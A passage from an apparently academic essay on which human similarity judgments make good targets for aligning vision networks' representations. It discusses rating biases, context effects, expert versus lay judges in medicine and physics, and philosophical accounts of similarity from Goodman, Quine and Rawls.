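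Mozer and colleagues treat the impression as a hidden quantity and infer it from the whole sequence of ratings, using a statistical model in which neighbouring trials can influence one another. A much simpler model shows the idea. Let $r_t$ be the rating on trial $t$, $s_t$ the impression behind it and $m$ the middle of the scale, and suppose that

$$r_t = s_t + \beta\,(r_{t-1} - m).$$

Ratings drift towards the previous rating if $\beta$ is positive and away from it if $\beta$ is negative. Subtracting the last term corrects a rating. On a scale from 1 to 9 with $\beta = 0.2$, a 7 that follows a 9 becomes 6.2, and a 7 that follows a 2 becomes 7.6.

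Mozer and colleagues tested their correction on people's estimates of length, where the right answers are known, and it reduced the error by more than 20%. This is good evidence that the method can bring judgments closer to the truth. However, judging a length is simpler than judging whether two animals are alike, and there is no independent measure of similarity to check corrected judgments against.

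Subtracting the term would add to the distortion if researchers assumed that ratings drifted towards the previous one when they actually moved away from it. Researchers can estimate $\beta$ from the data if they show the items in random order. After they allow for each person's habit of rating high or low, any remaining relation between successive ratings should come from the sequence itself. Mozer, Link and Pashler (2011), in *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments*, made such corrections without known right answers and report significant objective improvements.

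Random order matters a lot when correcting for dependence between successive ratings. Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, looked for this dependence in over 2.2 million Yelp ratings and 4.2 million Amazon ratings, where reviewers choose what to review and when. Someone who reviews three restaurants from a good holiday may give three high ratings because all three were good. Treating those high ratings as an effect of the sequence and correcting for it would remove part of a true difference between these restaurants and others.

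### The other items on the screen

Asking for a choice instead of a number avoids the drifting scale, but the choice depends on the alternatives. The classic demonstration is in Tversky (1977), *Features of Similarity*. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and gave two groups of 35 different third options:

| Options shown | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
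| With Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

When people chose which country was most similar to Austria, they picked Sweden more often than Hungary if the third option was Poland, but Hungary far more often than Sweden if it was Norway. Tversky explained this by how people group the countries. Poland and Hungary form a natural pair, which leaves Austria with Sweden, whereas Norway and Sweden form a pair that leaves Austria with Hungary. On his account, the features that define the groups then count for more, so Austria's similarity to each country really changes. Across 20 such pairs of sets, choices shifted in the predicted direction by an average of 9 percentage points.

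A softmax over fixed similarities can't reproduce a ratio of Sweden choices to Hungary choices that changes with the third country, because it implies that this ratio is constant. A network trained on such data would learn a compromise that depends on which third options the researchers happened to include.

A simpler explanation is that Norway may take votes from Sweden, because people who think Austria is like a Scandinavian country now have two to choose from. This could happen without anyone changing their view of Austria and Sweden. In Tversky's figures, 49% of the first group chose Sweden, so at least that many placed it above Hungary. In the second group, 60% chose Hungary, so at most 40% placed Sweden above it. With 35 people in each group, vote-splitting leaves a difference of only about three people unexplained.

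Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this by having people choose one of three options and then rank all three. Adding Norway can split the votes for Sweden, but it shouldn't change whether somebody ranks Sweden above Hungary unless the perceived similarity has changed. They ran four preregistered studies, two with countries and two with drawings of faces. In the choices, they replicated Tversky's effect at about half its size, averaging 4.75%. In the rankings, the shift with countries was −1.2 points among Dutch students and +1.2 among American online workers. One face study showed a shift of 17.5 points and the other a slight shift opposite to Tversky's prediction, and the four studies together showed no reliable effect on rankings.

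The third option clearly changes what people choose, but it is much less clear that it changes how similar things seem to them. This is fairly good news for someone building a target, since collecting rankings removes vote-splitting. A model that reweighted features to undo Tversky's effect could be correcting a distortion that barely existed.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, model context effects in human judgments and mention removing them as an alternative. They used answers from people who saw nine images in a grid and picked the two most like the one in the centre. They turned each answer into triplets of the two chosen images and one unchosen image, which became the odd one out. In their model, the central image determines a matrix $A_c$, and the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top A_c x_j$, where $x_i$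 and $x_j$ are the images' adjusted representations. Changing the central image therefore changes which directions in the space count most.

In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The model without context pairs the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles, and makes the dog the odd one out. The person was asked which images were most like a deer in the centre of the grid and passed over the canoe, and the context-sensitive model does the same. Across the networks tested, including ones already aligned with AligNet, context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%. This is a large gain, but some gain is unsurprising given how Born and colleagues built the triplets. The person's choice depended on the deer, and a model without context isn't given that image.

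In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) collected similarity judgments of medical pathology images and everyday household items, varying the context of the rating task, and trained vision models on the results. Their conference abstract reports "wide differentials" in performance between the context conditions, but doesn't give their size or say which context worked better. It also cautions that performance alone may be a poor measure of representational alignment. This is weak evidence about how to correct a target, but it does suggest that researchers can't assume training will remove the effects of context.

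In a companion project, *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Del Sordo, Daggett and colleagues (2026) collected odd-one-out judgments of microscope images of tissue in three explicit contexts. In the narrow condition all three images show the same pathology, in the intermediate one they show the same tissue with different pathologies, and in the broad one both tissue and pathology vary. The intermediate judgments could be a starting point for training a network to tell diseases apart within one tissue. Subtracting the effect of context would require a context-free measure of similarity, which none of the three conditions provides.

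### Who chose the pairs

The choice of items to judge can bias an evaluation even when the judgments themselves are perfect. Hoppe and colleagues ran a small pilot on a company's support tickets. For each of 20 tickets, they took the six nearest neighbours in Algorithm 1's representation and asked three annotators to rate how similar each neighbour was to the original. If Algorithm 1 wrongly placed a very similar ticket far away, the annotators never saw it, so the evaluation did not penalise Algorithm 1 for missing it or credit another method that would have found it. The researchers say that this biases their whole evaluation set towards Algorithm 1's representation.

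However, when the researchers converted the ratings into triplets and compared ten algorithms, Algorithm 1 did not do best. Algorithm 7 did best for two of the three annotators, in one case tied with another algorithm, and Algorithm 4 did best for the third by a single triplet. The sample is small, with 136 to 165 triplets per annotator. Selecting the neighbours with Algorithm 1 can also lower its score, because it places all six close to the original ticket and then has to rank items that it hardly distinguishes.

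In the story competition, using a network to select the test items seems to have lowered that network's score. Two randomly chosen stories usually have almost nothing in common, so Hatzel and colleagues used their own network, story-emb, to find candidates that were at least somewhat similar to the anchor. They then kept only triplets on which two commercial language models disagreed, so that annotators would spend their time on hard cases. On the finished test, story-emb scored 63.25%, below the 66.75% of e5, the more general network from which they had built it. The organisers attribute this to the selection, which had in effect picked triplets that were difficult for story-emb. Selecting test items with an algorithm can therefore raise its score, by leaving out cases it misses, or lower it, by concentrating on cases it finds difficult. Which effect is larger depends on how the triplets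 were drawn.

Random selection avoids both problems. *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) paired words from a list at random and asked people which of two pairs was more similar. But random pairs rarely test fine distinctions, a weakness shared by the random triplets in THINGS. A compromise is to draw some items at random and others from the neighbours of several algorithms, record each item's chance of being drawn, and weight each answer by the inverse of that chance. An answer about a pair with a one-in-a-hundred chance then counts a hundred times, but weighting cannot make up for pairs that could never be drawn.

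AligNet has a version of this problem because its teacher network supplies both the clusters from which triplets are drawn and the answers to those triplets. If the teacher puts a lizard in a cluster of plants, the training set will tend to pair that lizard with plants.

### A bias that nobody has named

Each of these corrections assumes a particular source of error: independent mistakes by judges, a preference for the first option, the influence of one rating on the next, or vote splitting between similar options. Researchers can then use the data to estimate the size of the effect, but they can rarely tell from the data that they assumed the wrong source of error.

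Agreement rates between judges can sometimes reveal shared errors. With four or more judges, there are more agreement rates than accuracies to estimate, so if some judges agree with each other more often than their accuracies allow, the estimates will fit the agreement rates poorly. Researchers can then look for what those judges have in common. This check can't detect an error that all the judges share to the same degree.

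If untrained judges all grouped skin lesions by pigment, pigment would still dominate the target after researchers randomized the order of the trials, varied the third image, drew the lesions at random and estimated each judge's accuracy. If one judge ignored pigment and looked at the features that matter for the diagnosis, the Dawid–Skene procedure would probably rate that judge the least accurate. Researchers would need information beyond these judgments to find the mistake, such as a biopsy result or a judge who has learned through training what a biopsy would show.

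## Using experts as the judges

Experts could supply knowledge that untrained judges lack. Dermatologists learn from biopsy results which of the lesions they examined were cancers, and that experience may change which lesions look alike to them. If it does, a network that matches their similarity judgments would tend to place lesions near others with the same diagnosis, without anyone first having to identify the errors in novices' judgments. This approach assumes that expert training brings people's similarity judgments closer to what the network's later task requires, and that experts agree enough to provide a single target.

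### How training changes similarity

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The participants grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without working them out on paper.

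The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects and terms in them. All eight put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven put together two about blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems by the physical law behind the solution. Six of them put together two problems that conservation of energy solves, although the wording and the diagrams had little in common. Both groups made about the same number of categories (8.4 for the PhD students, 8.6 for the undergraduates), and both sorted the problems nearly the same way a second time. The researchers therefore could not have used consistency to decide which group to trust. Choosing the group whose members agreed more would have slightly favored the wrong one, since the undergraduates were more unanimous about their typical pairs.

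Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied roughly independently. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted them entirely by surface features, and labelled two momentum problems "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy. A physics professor disagreed with the researchers' classification on one problem, and a graduate student disagreed on four. These are single cases, but they suggest that graduate students and professors would give somewhat different alignment targets.

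Eight undergraduates are also too few to show how much beginners vary. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh (2013) repeated the exercise with three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and found a much wider spread of expertise than the original study had suggested. Some people in a large untrained group may already judge much as experts do.

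The study of physicians, *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task*, used triplets, which is closer to how researchers collect alignment targets. Eleven practising endocrinologists, eight medical residents and 15 medical students each saw ten triplets of hypothetical patients with diabetes and chose which of two patients belonged with a third. One option resembled the third patient in obvious ways, such as age and sex, and the other shared something that mattered for diagnosis or treatment. In one triplet, two patients needed insulin but could not inject it safely at home, one because of blindness and the other because of arthritis.

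The endocrinologists chose the medically relevant match 56% of the time, the residents 51% and the students 30%. The difference between endocrinologists and students is clear even in this small sample, but with two options, 56% is close to an even split. Most of the endocrinologists chose the medically relevant match in only five of the ten triplets, so a target built from their majority answers would have followed the surface resemblance half the time. This may not be a failure, because they were told that there were no right or wrong answers, and a patient's age and sex do matter to a doctor. They may have had other kinds of relevance in mind than the physicians who wrote the triplets.

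*Study Examines Memory in Birdwatchers* (Neuroscience News) reports that taxonomic features influenced expert birdwatchers' similarity judgments most strongly, while matched controls relied on colour. Duyck, Martens and colleagues (2021) compared 20 ornithologists with novices and found that the ornithologists' judgments were more fine-grained, varied more with the task, and agreed better with one another. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that the researchers also scanned both groups' brains while participants distinguished 24 types of bird. The ornithologists' patterns of brain activity separated the birds more distinctly and corresponded more closely to their similarity judgments.

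The evidence from chess bears only indirectly on alignment targets because it concerns brain activity rather than similarity judgments. In *The effects of learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 experts and 20 novices during a chess task. Their 2024 report under the same title describes the method with a smaller group of novices. Players saw 40 boards that varied in appearance, in whether they contained a checkmate, and in the type of checkmate, and judged which of two successive boards was better strategically. In the experts' higher brain regions, a straight boundary could separate the activity patterns for strategically different boards. In a neural network, this kind of separation helps a simple classifier learn from few examples, because simple classifiers usually draw straight boundaries in the network's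 representation.

### Whether experts see new features or weigh old ones differently

Experts might give more weight to features that novices also notice, or they might see features that novices don't. The difference matters for a network because reweighting existing features is much easier than creating new ones.

Roads and colleagues modelled the first possibility with skin lesions. They took their map of novices' judgments, in which harmless and malignant lesions overlap heavily, kept each lesion's position on it and calculated how much weight each dimension should get to tell melanomas from harmless lesions. They treat these weights as the ones an expert would use. The weighted distance between lesions $i$ and $j$ is, in the simplest case,

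$$d_w(i,j) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k w_k (z_{ik} - z_{jk})^2},$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the position of lesion $i$ on dimension $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that dimension. Suppose one dimension is pigment and another is the shape of the border. Lesions A and B differ by 3 in pigment and 1 in border, while A and C differ by 1 in pigment and 3 in border. With equal weights, both pairs are 3.16 apart. If pigment gets a weight of 0.2 and border 1.8, A and B are 1.90 apart and A and C are 4.05 apart. An expert and a novice could use the same map and disagree about which lesion is closer to A.

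For each lesion, the model calculates how much of its total similarity to all the others comes from lesions in its own class. The two classes are nearly equal in size, so complete mixing would give a share of about 0.5. Among the 48 images in the study's diagnosis test, the average share was 0.60 for melanomas and 0.57 for harmless lesions, a modest separation that also depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance in the model. Before training, the shares hardly predicted which of these images undergraduates would diagnose correctly (a correlation of 0.15). After 384 practice trials with feedback, the correlation was 0.66. This is fairly good evidence that novices' judgments contain some of the structure that people use once they learn to diagnose, but it doesn't show that dermatologists use only that structure.

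The physics experiments also suggest that expertise adds new features. When Chi and colleagues asked which features of a problem had suggested an approach, two physicists named features the text often doesn't state, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces. Two novices named objects and terms from the text, such as friction. In a separate task, experts and novices circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, and the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. The experts seem to have derived their additional features from words the novices also noticed.

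If experts rely on a feature that a network doesn't encode, a linear transform like those fitted to THINGS can't reproduce their judgments, and the network itself must change.

### Radiologists' ratings as a target

Researchers at the University of Chicago used experts' similarity judgments as a training target well before AligNet. They wanted to show radiologists past cases, with known diagnoses, that resembled a new lesion on a mammogram, so they needed a measure of similarity that radiologists would accept.

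In *Investigation of Similarity Measures for Selection of Similar Images in Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Muramatsu, 2008), ten breast radiologists rated the similarity of 300 pairs of masses and 300 pairs of clustered microcalcifications (groups of tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer). They scored each pair from 0 ("not similar at all") to 1 ("almost identical"), based on their overall impression for diagnosis. The average of the ten ratings became the "gold standard".

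Measures based on how likely each lesion was to be malignant matched this standard poorly. Two lesions that are equally likely to be cancer can look quite different to a radiologist, for instance if one has a suspicious edge and the other a suspicious density. So radiologists' similarity judgments contain something other than a diagnosis, even when researchers ask for an impression relevant to diagnosis. This could help a network used to find comparable cases, but it also means that biopsy results and radiologists' similarity judgments are different targets.

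The researchers then trained a small neural network on the average ratings. It took measured features of the lesions and produced a similarity score for each pair, so it learned to score similarity without learning a separate representation of each lesion. *Investigation of psychophysical similarity measures for selection of similar images* reports that, for pairs of microcalcifications held out of training, the network's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.71, against 0.58 for a measure based on plain distances between features. The researchers used the same held-out test to choose the best combination of seven features, so 0.71 is probably a little too high.

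They also compared each radiologist's ratings with the average of the other nine. The correlation averaged 0.69, with a spread of 0.07, so the network predicts the group's opinion about as well as a single radiologist does.

That is some way from the best possible score. Suppose each rating is an impression that all radiologists share plus independent noise, and that any two radiologists' ratings correlate at $\rho$. The correlation between one radiologist and the average of nine others is then

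$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/9}}.$$

Setting this to 0.69 gives a $\rho$ of about 0.52, so two radiologists agree only moderately. Averaging ten of them cancels much of the noise, so a model that captured their shared impression perfectly would correlate with the average at about 0.96, far above the network's 0.71. Like the noise ceiling for THINGS, the 0.96 figure reflects how well the judges agree, not how often they are right.

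Muramatsu also tested whether the retrieved images helped with diagnosis. Eleven radiologists judged 60 masses, half of them malignant, first without and then with similar images of known diagnosis. The images made little difference to how well the radiologists separated malignant from benign masses. Their confidence moved in the right direction more often than the wrong one, and Muramatsu notes that the test was small and contained many extremely difficult cases. Still, the study only weakly supports the idea that matching expert similarity improves diagnosis. The radiologists already had the relevant knowledge, so a network that learned from the same ratings might gain more than they did from seeing the images.

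### One dermatologist and a language model

Kabus, Hindel and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Multimodal Chronic Wound Embeddings with Expert Triplet Agreement*, used 53 photographs from 21 patients with a rare inherited disease that makes the skin blister and leaves chronic wounds. For each of 513 randomly selected triplets, one dermatologist chose which of two wound images more closely resembled a reference image. The researchers compared these answers with the distances in various networks' representations, using a score that gives each reference image equal weight and would be 50% for guessing.

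| System | Agreement with the dermatologist |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, a medical model, from images | 50.3% |
| DINOv3, a general vision network | 66.9% |
| DermLIP, a network trained on skin images | 67.9% |
| Adapted system, from written descriptions only | 67.4% |
| Adapted system, from images only | 71.6% |
| Adapted system, from both | 73.5% |

To adapt the image side, Kabus and colleagues kept DermLIP fixed and trained a small module on top of it to emphasize certain parts of a wound. The module learned to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar representations, while extra terms in the loss kept it from giving every wound the same representation. This step used no similarity judgments.

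The text side did use similarity judgments, but a language model made them. A dermatologist had described features of each wound such as depth, inflammation and new tissue. The researchers instructed the language model gpt-oss-120b to act as a specialist in the disease, then asked it whether one described wound was more similar to a second or to a third. They collected answers to 68,913 of the 70,278 possible questions about the 53 cases.

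A method called soft ordinal embedding turned these answers into positions in space. It is "ordinal" because it uses only the order of two distances and no measure of how much they differ. If the model judged wound $i$ closer to $j$ than to $k$, that triplet contributes the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \delta + d(i,j) - d(i,k)\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two wounds' current positions and $\delta$ is a margin. Kabus and colleagues set the margin to zero. If $d(i,j)$ is 0.5 and $d(i,k)$ is 0.9, the order is already right and the loss is zero. If the two distances are the other way round, the loss is 0.4, and training moves $i$ and $j$ together and $i$ and $k$ apart. The method is "soft" because a large violation costs more than a small one, where a simple count would treat them alike. Wounds start at arbitrary positions and move until the total loss stops falling.

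With a margin of zero, placing every wound at the same point would also give zero loss, so a good result depends on where the wounds start and when training stops. The method places only the wounds in the triplets, so a new patient's wound has no position until somebody asks more questions about it, whereas an adjusted network can place any new image immediately.

The language model supplied the large number of answers needed to build a good space. When the researchers fitted the positions to only 1% of its answers, agreement with the dermatologist fell from 67.4% to 62.6%, and with 0.1% it fell to 55.2%. The dermatologist's own 513 answers cover about 0.7% of the possible triplets, so they would probably have been too few for this method. Answering all 70,278 triplets at three seconds each, the usual pace in THINGS, would take a person almost 59 hours.

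The choice of substitute mattered too. MedGemma, a model adapted to medicine, gave a space that agreed with the dermatologist on only 61.1% of triplets, and the figure for a smaller version of the general model was 61.7%. Based on three models and one disease, Kabus and colleagues suggest that general reasoning ability matters more than medical fine-tuning for these comparisons.

The study used the real expert's triplets for evaluation, so it shows how to measure agreement with an expert more than how to train on an expert's judgments. Those judgments still influenced the system indirectly, because the researchers compared numbers of dimensions, language models and training losses on the same 513 triplets. They also gave images a weight of 0.7 when combining the two sources because images had performed better. With many settings compared on one small test, some of the advantage over DermLIP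 probably comes from choosing settings that happened to suit these triplets. Each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points, and more in practice because the triplets reuse the same 53 photographs. The gain of 5.6 points is encouraging, but the 1.9 points from adding text to images could easily be chance.

### Different experts, different similarities

Experts' judgments also depend on what they do with the items. In a 1997 study that *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* summarizes, Medin and colleagues asked several kinds of tree expert to sort trees. Taxonomists tended to group them by evolutionary relationship. Landscape architects and maintenance workers grouped them by use, into categories such as weed trees and ornamental flowering trees. The landscape architects also showed sophisticated knowledge of evolutionary relationships when asked to draw inferences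 about the trees, so their sorting reflected their purpose rather than a lack of knowledge. In a related study that the paper also summarizes, commercial fishermen often sorted fish by commercial value and behaviour, while undergraduates generally sorted them by appearance.

Experience can also change which members of a category seem typical. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to judge 48 trees by how good an example of a tree each one was. The two groups' answers differed in structure, and neither group simply judged the trees most like the others to be the best examples.

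Pooling judgments from experts with different purposes can produce a target that suits none of them. Suppose half the judges are botanists, who pair a maple with another maple because they are related, and half are gardeners, who pair it with a cherry because both are ornamental. A network trained on the pooled answers learns that the first maple is equally close to the other maple and the cherry, which matches neither group's judgments.

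It makes sense to choose experts whose purpose matches the network's. A network that will identify species should learn from taxonomists, and one that will help plan a park should learn from landscape architects. The choice is harder for a network with many uses. Duyck and colleagues found that ornithologists' judgments depended on the task more than novices' did, so even one group of experts may supply several similarity structures. Roads and colleagues mention a method that could help, in which different populations share one set of positions but each has its own weights for the dimensions. A network could then keep one representation and switch weights for each use. This works only if the groups differ just in how much weight they give each dimension, but the physics experiments suggest that some groups perceive different features.

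### Few judges, narrow skills

Experts are hard to recruit. The endocrinology study contacted 159 specialists by email; 15 began the task and 11 finished it. Roads and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding and paying qualified experts as one reason to rely on novices' similarity judgments. THINGS has answers from more than 12,000 people, more than any medical specialty could supply for a task about one disease.

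A single judge's answers also don't show how reliable that judge is. Suppose the dermatologist in the wound study differed at random from the consensus specialists would reach on 15% of the triplets. A system that agreed with this dermatologist 73.5% of the time would then agree with that consensus on about 84% of triplets, if the two sets of errors were unrelated. If the dermatologist differed on only 5%, the system would agree with the consensus on about 76%. The 513 answers don't show which estimate is closer to the truth. Repeating some triplets would measure the dermatologist's consistency, but finding a personal habit, such as giving unusual weight to depth, would require a second dermatologist.

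When several experts judged the same things, their agreement varied widely. Ornithologists agreed with each other more than novices did, perhaps because they had all learned the same classification of species. The Chicago radiologists agreed only moderately. Roads and colleagues cite evidence that experts agree rather poorly on whether a lesion has varied colour or an irregular outline, two features that doctors learn to look for in melanoma. Statistical pooling could reduce the noise in such judgments, but only where more than one expert has made them.

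Expertise is also narrow. *Beyond perceptual expertise* defines it as performing consistently better in a specific domain than novices do, and better than the expert does in other domains. It gives the example of a footballer who may be bad at pitching baseballs. There is no reason to think a dermatologist's answer about a dog, a wolf and a car is better than anyone else's. Expert judgments therefore suit the local structure of one domain, and the global structure has to come from another source.

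Experts often make finer distinctions within their domain. *Avian agnosia*, a paper about knowledge of birds, cites studies in which experts sorted objects from their own domain into more groups than novices did. It also describes a computer model in which showing one kind of animal more often during training moved its members further apart in the model's representation. Expertise can also change which items are grouped together. The physics students and undergraduates made almost the same number of groups but put different problems in them.

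### The case for lay comparisons

Ørting, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *Feature learning based on visual similarity triplets in medical image analysis*, propose that laypeople's similarity judgments could be more consistent than experts' grades of emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue. Specialists usually grade it by estimating what percentage of a lung region is affected, on a six-step scale. The boundary between healthy and diseased tissue is hard to see, and grades for the same scan vary considerably. People are sometimes better at comparing things than at rating them, so Ørting and colleagues suggest asking which of two scan images looks more like a third. Non-experts could answer this with a little instruction, at much lower cost, and their answers might also reveal patterns that current medical definitions leave out.

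The experiment did not test that proposal directly, because Ørting and colleagues simulated the similarity judgments from experts' grades. If two lungs had close grades and a third had a distant one, the first two counted as the more similar pair. The researchers trained networks on triplets from about half of the 1,947 people in a screening study and tested them on the rest. With the better method of choosing training triplets, the networks paired the wrong scans in 9.4% of triplets when two scans showed at most half the region affected and the third showed more. An untrained network did so in 29.2%. When the triplets contrasted no emphysema with any, the error rate was 39.0% for the trained networks and 48.9% for the untrained one. So a network can learn about the disease from similarity triplets, at least when the differences are large. But these triplets contained whatever errors the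 experts had made in grading, so they can't show that lay judgments vary less.

The evidence about real lay judgments is limited and mixed. In earlier work, the team found that it could use triplets from online workers to identify the type of emphysema better than chance. But its preliminary results indicated that the workers' triplets were too few or too noisy to train the networks in the 2018 study.

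Lower variation would not be enough either. Ørting and colleagues acknowledge that some workers might focus on irrelevant features, such as the size and shape of the lung. If nearly all of them did, they would share a bias, as the undergraduates in the physics study did, and close agreement would not reveal it.

The proposal also makes two changes at once, replacing grades with comparisons and experts with laypeople. The argument that comparisons are easier than ratings supports only the first change, and specialists can also answer triplets, as the dermatologist in the wound study did. A fair test would collect both grades and comparisons from specialists and laypeople on the same scans, then check all four sets against a measure that doesn't depend on visual judgment, such as a lung function test.

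## Similarity judgments people would endorse on reflection

Ordinary participants might also provide a better target if they judged under better conditions. To collect judgments that participants would endorse, researchers would tell each participant the relevant facts, point out conflicts among their answers and let them revise. This procedure resembles full-information theories in ethics, which define a person's good as what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The procedure assumes that reflection can reach a definite answer about how similar two things are, and there is an old argument that no such answer exists.

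### Similar in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". One of his arguments is that counting shared properties can't measure how alike two things are, because if every possible grouping of things counts as a property, every pair shares the same number. In a world that contains only a dog, a wolf and a car, the dog and the wolf share two groupings (the pair itself and the group of all three), and so do the dog and the car. In a world of $n$ things, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ groupings, so any two of the 1,854 objects in THINGS would share $2^{1852}$.

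Goodman agrees that counting only the properties that matter comes closer to capturing similarity, but argues that which properties matter changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about where they are going. Or suppose one glass contains water, a second hydrochloric acid and a third water with red vegetable dye. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colourless, but for a thirsty person the first and third belong together.

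So a triplet question is incomplete without a purpose. In THINGS, each participant had to supply one. The pilot and the passenger would still disagree about the bags if they had more facts or thought longer, because neither has made a mistake. An endorsed judgment therefore needs a stated purpose, and we can expect two people to agree only if they are judging for the same one.

Goodman thinks that stating the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant. Saying what something moves in relation to completes a statement about motion, but saying that two things are similar in having a certain property only says that both have it. If a network only needs to tell melanomas from harmless lesions, judgments of which lesions are similar *in diagnosis* add nothing to a list of diagnoses, and researchers might as well train on the list. Similarity judgments are more useful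 when a purpose requires weighing many properties at once and nobody can write down the weights. Finding past cases that will help a radiologist think about a new one is probably such a purpose.

Goodman is also sceptical of laboratory measurements of similarity, even for simple qualities such as pitch. It isn't obvious, for example, whether middle C is more like the C an octave above it or the D next to it. He holds that laboratory results "create rather than reflect" a measure of similarity, because no one can hold ordinary conditions steady enough to check the results against them. That seems right about judgments made without a purpose. But when someone is choosing a drink, grouping acid with water is an error, whoever makes the judgment.

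### The whale

W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, was also dissatisfied with similarity as a concept, but he described how people's sense of it improves. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012) on the philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts, he says people are born with a sense of what is like what, presumably because natural selection favoured animals whose expectations came true. This sense changes as a person matures, and "turns multiple". Eventually people adopt standards from scientific theory, by which things are similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science."

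One of his examples, according to the reading notes of Obsidian Rook (2021), is that people once classed whales and dolphins as fish and later came to regard the resemblance as superficial. The earlier grouping relied on shape and life in the sea, while the later one relies on lungs, warm blood and milk and supports better guesses about traits nobody has checked yet. For example, someone who learns that cows have a diaphragm would be right to guess that whales have one too, but someone who learns that sharks have gills would be wrong to guess the same of whales.

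Reflection on similarity can aim for groupings that predict more. A person who stops grouping whales with sharks and starts grouping them with cows has made this kind of improvement. But the facts don't lead everyone to regroup whales this way. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes a 2021 argument by Soares, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that if "fish" means every descendant of the last common ancestor of everything that is clearly a fish, then dolphins are fish, and so are humans, frogs and birds. Soares, who knows that dolphins are mammals, concludes that the word should be based on features relevant to people instead of ancestry. *Are Whales Fish?*, an essay published by The MIT Press Reader, reaches the opposite verdict, arguing that whales are no longer fish because almost all educated people are now confident that they aren't.

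Quine's remark that people develop more than one sense of similarity also matters for how researchers ask for judgments. A marine biologist who groups whales with cows can still see that a whale is shaped like a shark. If she answers in three seconds, the usual time in THINGS, she may well go by shape, and her answer wouldn't show which grouping she endorses for a given purpose.

### Which judgments to start from

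John Rawls faced a related problem in ethics. People make countless judgments about what is fair, many of them hasty or self-interested, and a theory of justice can't fit them all. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) restricts the evidence in two steps. He first describes competent judges, who are of normal intelligence, know the facts of the case, can imagine other people's interests as their own, and are willing to change their minds. He doesn't define them by their verdicts, because it would then be circular to use those verdicts as evidence for principles. Anyone choosing judges of similarity has the same reason not to select those who already group the items in the desired way.

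He then lists seven conditions for a considered judgment. They apply fairly well to similarity judgments too. The first row of the table combines two of them.

| Rawls's condition | Counterpart in a similarity task |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to fear and nothing to gain from the verdict | Pay doesn't depend on the answer or reward haste |
| The case is real, familiar and preferably not very difficult | The items come from the network's eventual task |
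| The judge has looked carefully into the facts | The judge knows what the items are and which facts bear on the purpose |
| The judge feels certain | The judge reports confidence, and researchers set guesses aside |
| Competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places | The same judge on another day, and other judges, give the same answer |
| The judge doesn't reach the verdict by deliberately applying a principle | The judge compares the items before hearing any rule for comparing them |

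The THINGS answers would fail several of these, because the pay rewarded speed, people saw the photographs without further information, and they didn't always give the same answer when asked again.

The agreement condition would exclude many informative judgments. Rawls says that if a third of competent judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the other way and a third are unsure, none of their verdicts should count. Dropping disputed triplets would leave mostly easy ones, such as the dog, the wolf and the car, and little information about which lesions or finches are nearest neighbours, a question on which judges often differ.

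Rawls can leave out the disputed cases at first because his principles can decide them later. He looks for a small set of principles that would lead a competent person, applying them deliberately, to the same verdicts the judges reached without them in each case. Fitting a similarity space to triplet judgments is similar, since the space also reproduces the judgments and extends to triplets nobody has judged. But Rawls requires principles that an ordinary person can understand in ordinary language, whereas a participant can't look at 66 numbers per object and say whether she agrees with them.

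People can also use the principles to reject some of the judgments the principles were drawn from. Rawls's example is that people often blame others for traits they couldn't have changed, then withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a rule they accept. He adds that it is desirable, though not essential, to find out why the original judgment was wrong, for instance because of a false belief or a narrow bias.

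Rawls later called this two-way adjustment reflective equilibrium. The procedure is to collect considered judgments, state the principle that seems to underlie them, look for cases where judgment and principle conflict, revise whichever seems mistaken, and repeat until no conflict remains.

### Five triplets

Suppose researchers are building a network to help zoo vets guess how an unfamiliar animal's body works. They explain this purpose to a volunteer, who then judges which of two animals is more similar to a third.

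| Animal | Options | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whale | shark or cow | shark |
| Dolphin | tuna or dog | dog |
| Bat | sparrow or mouse | mouse |
| Penguin | seal or sparrow | sparrow |
| Crocodile | lizard or sparrow | lizard |

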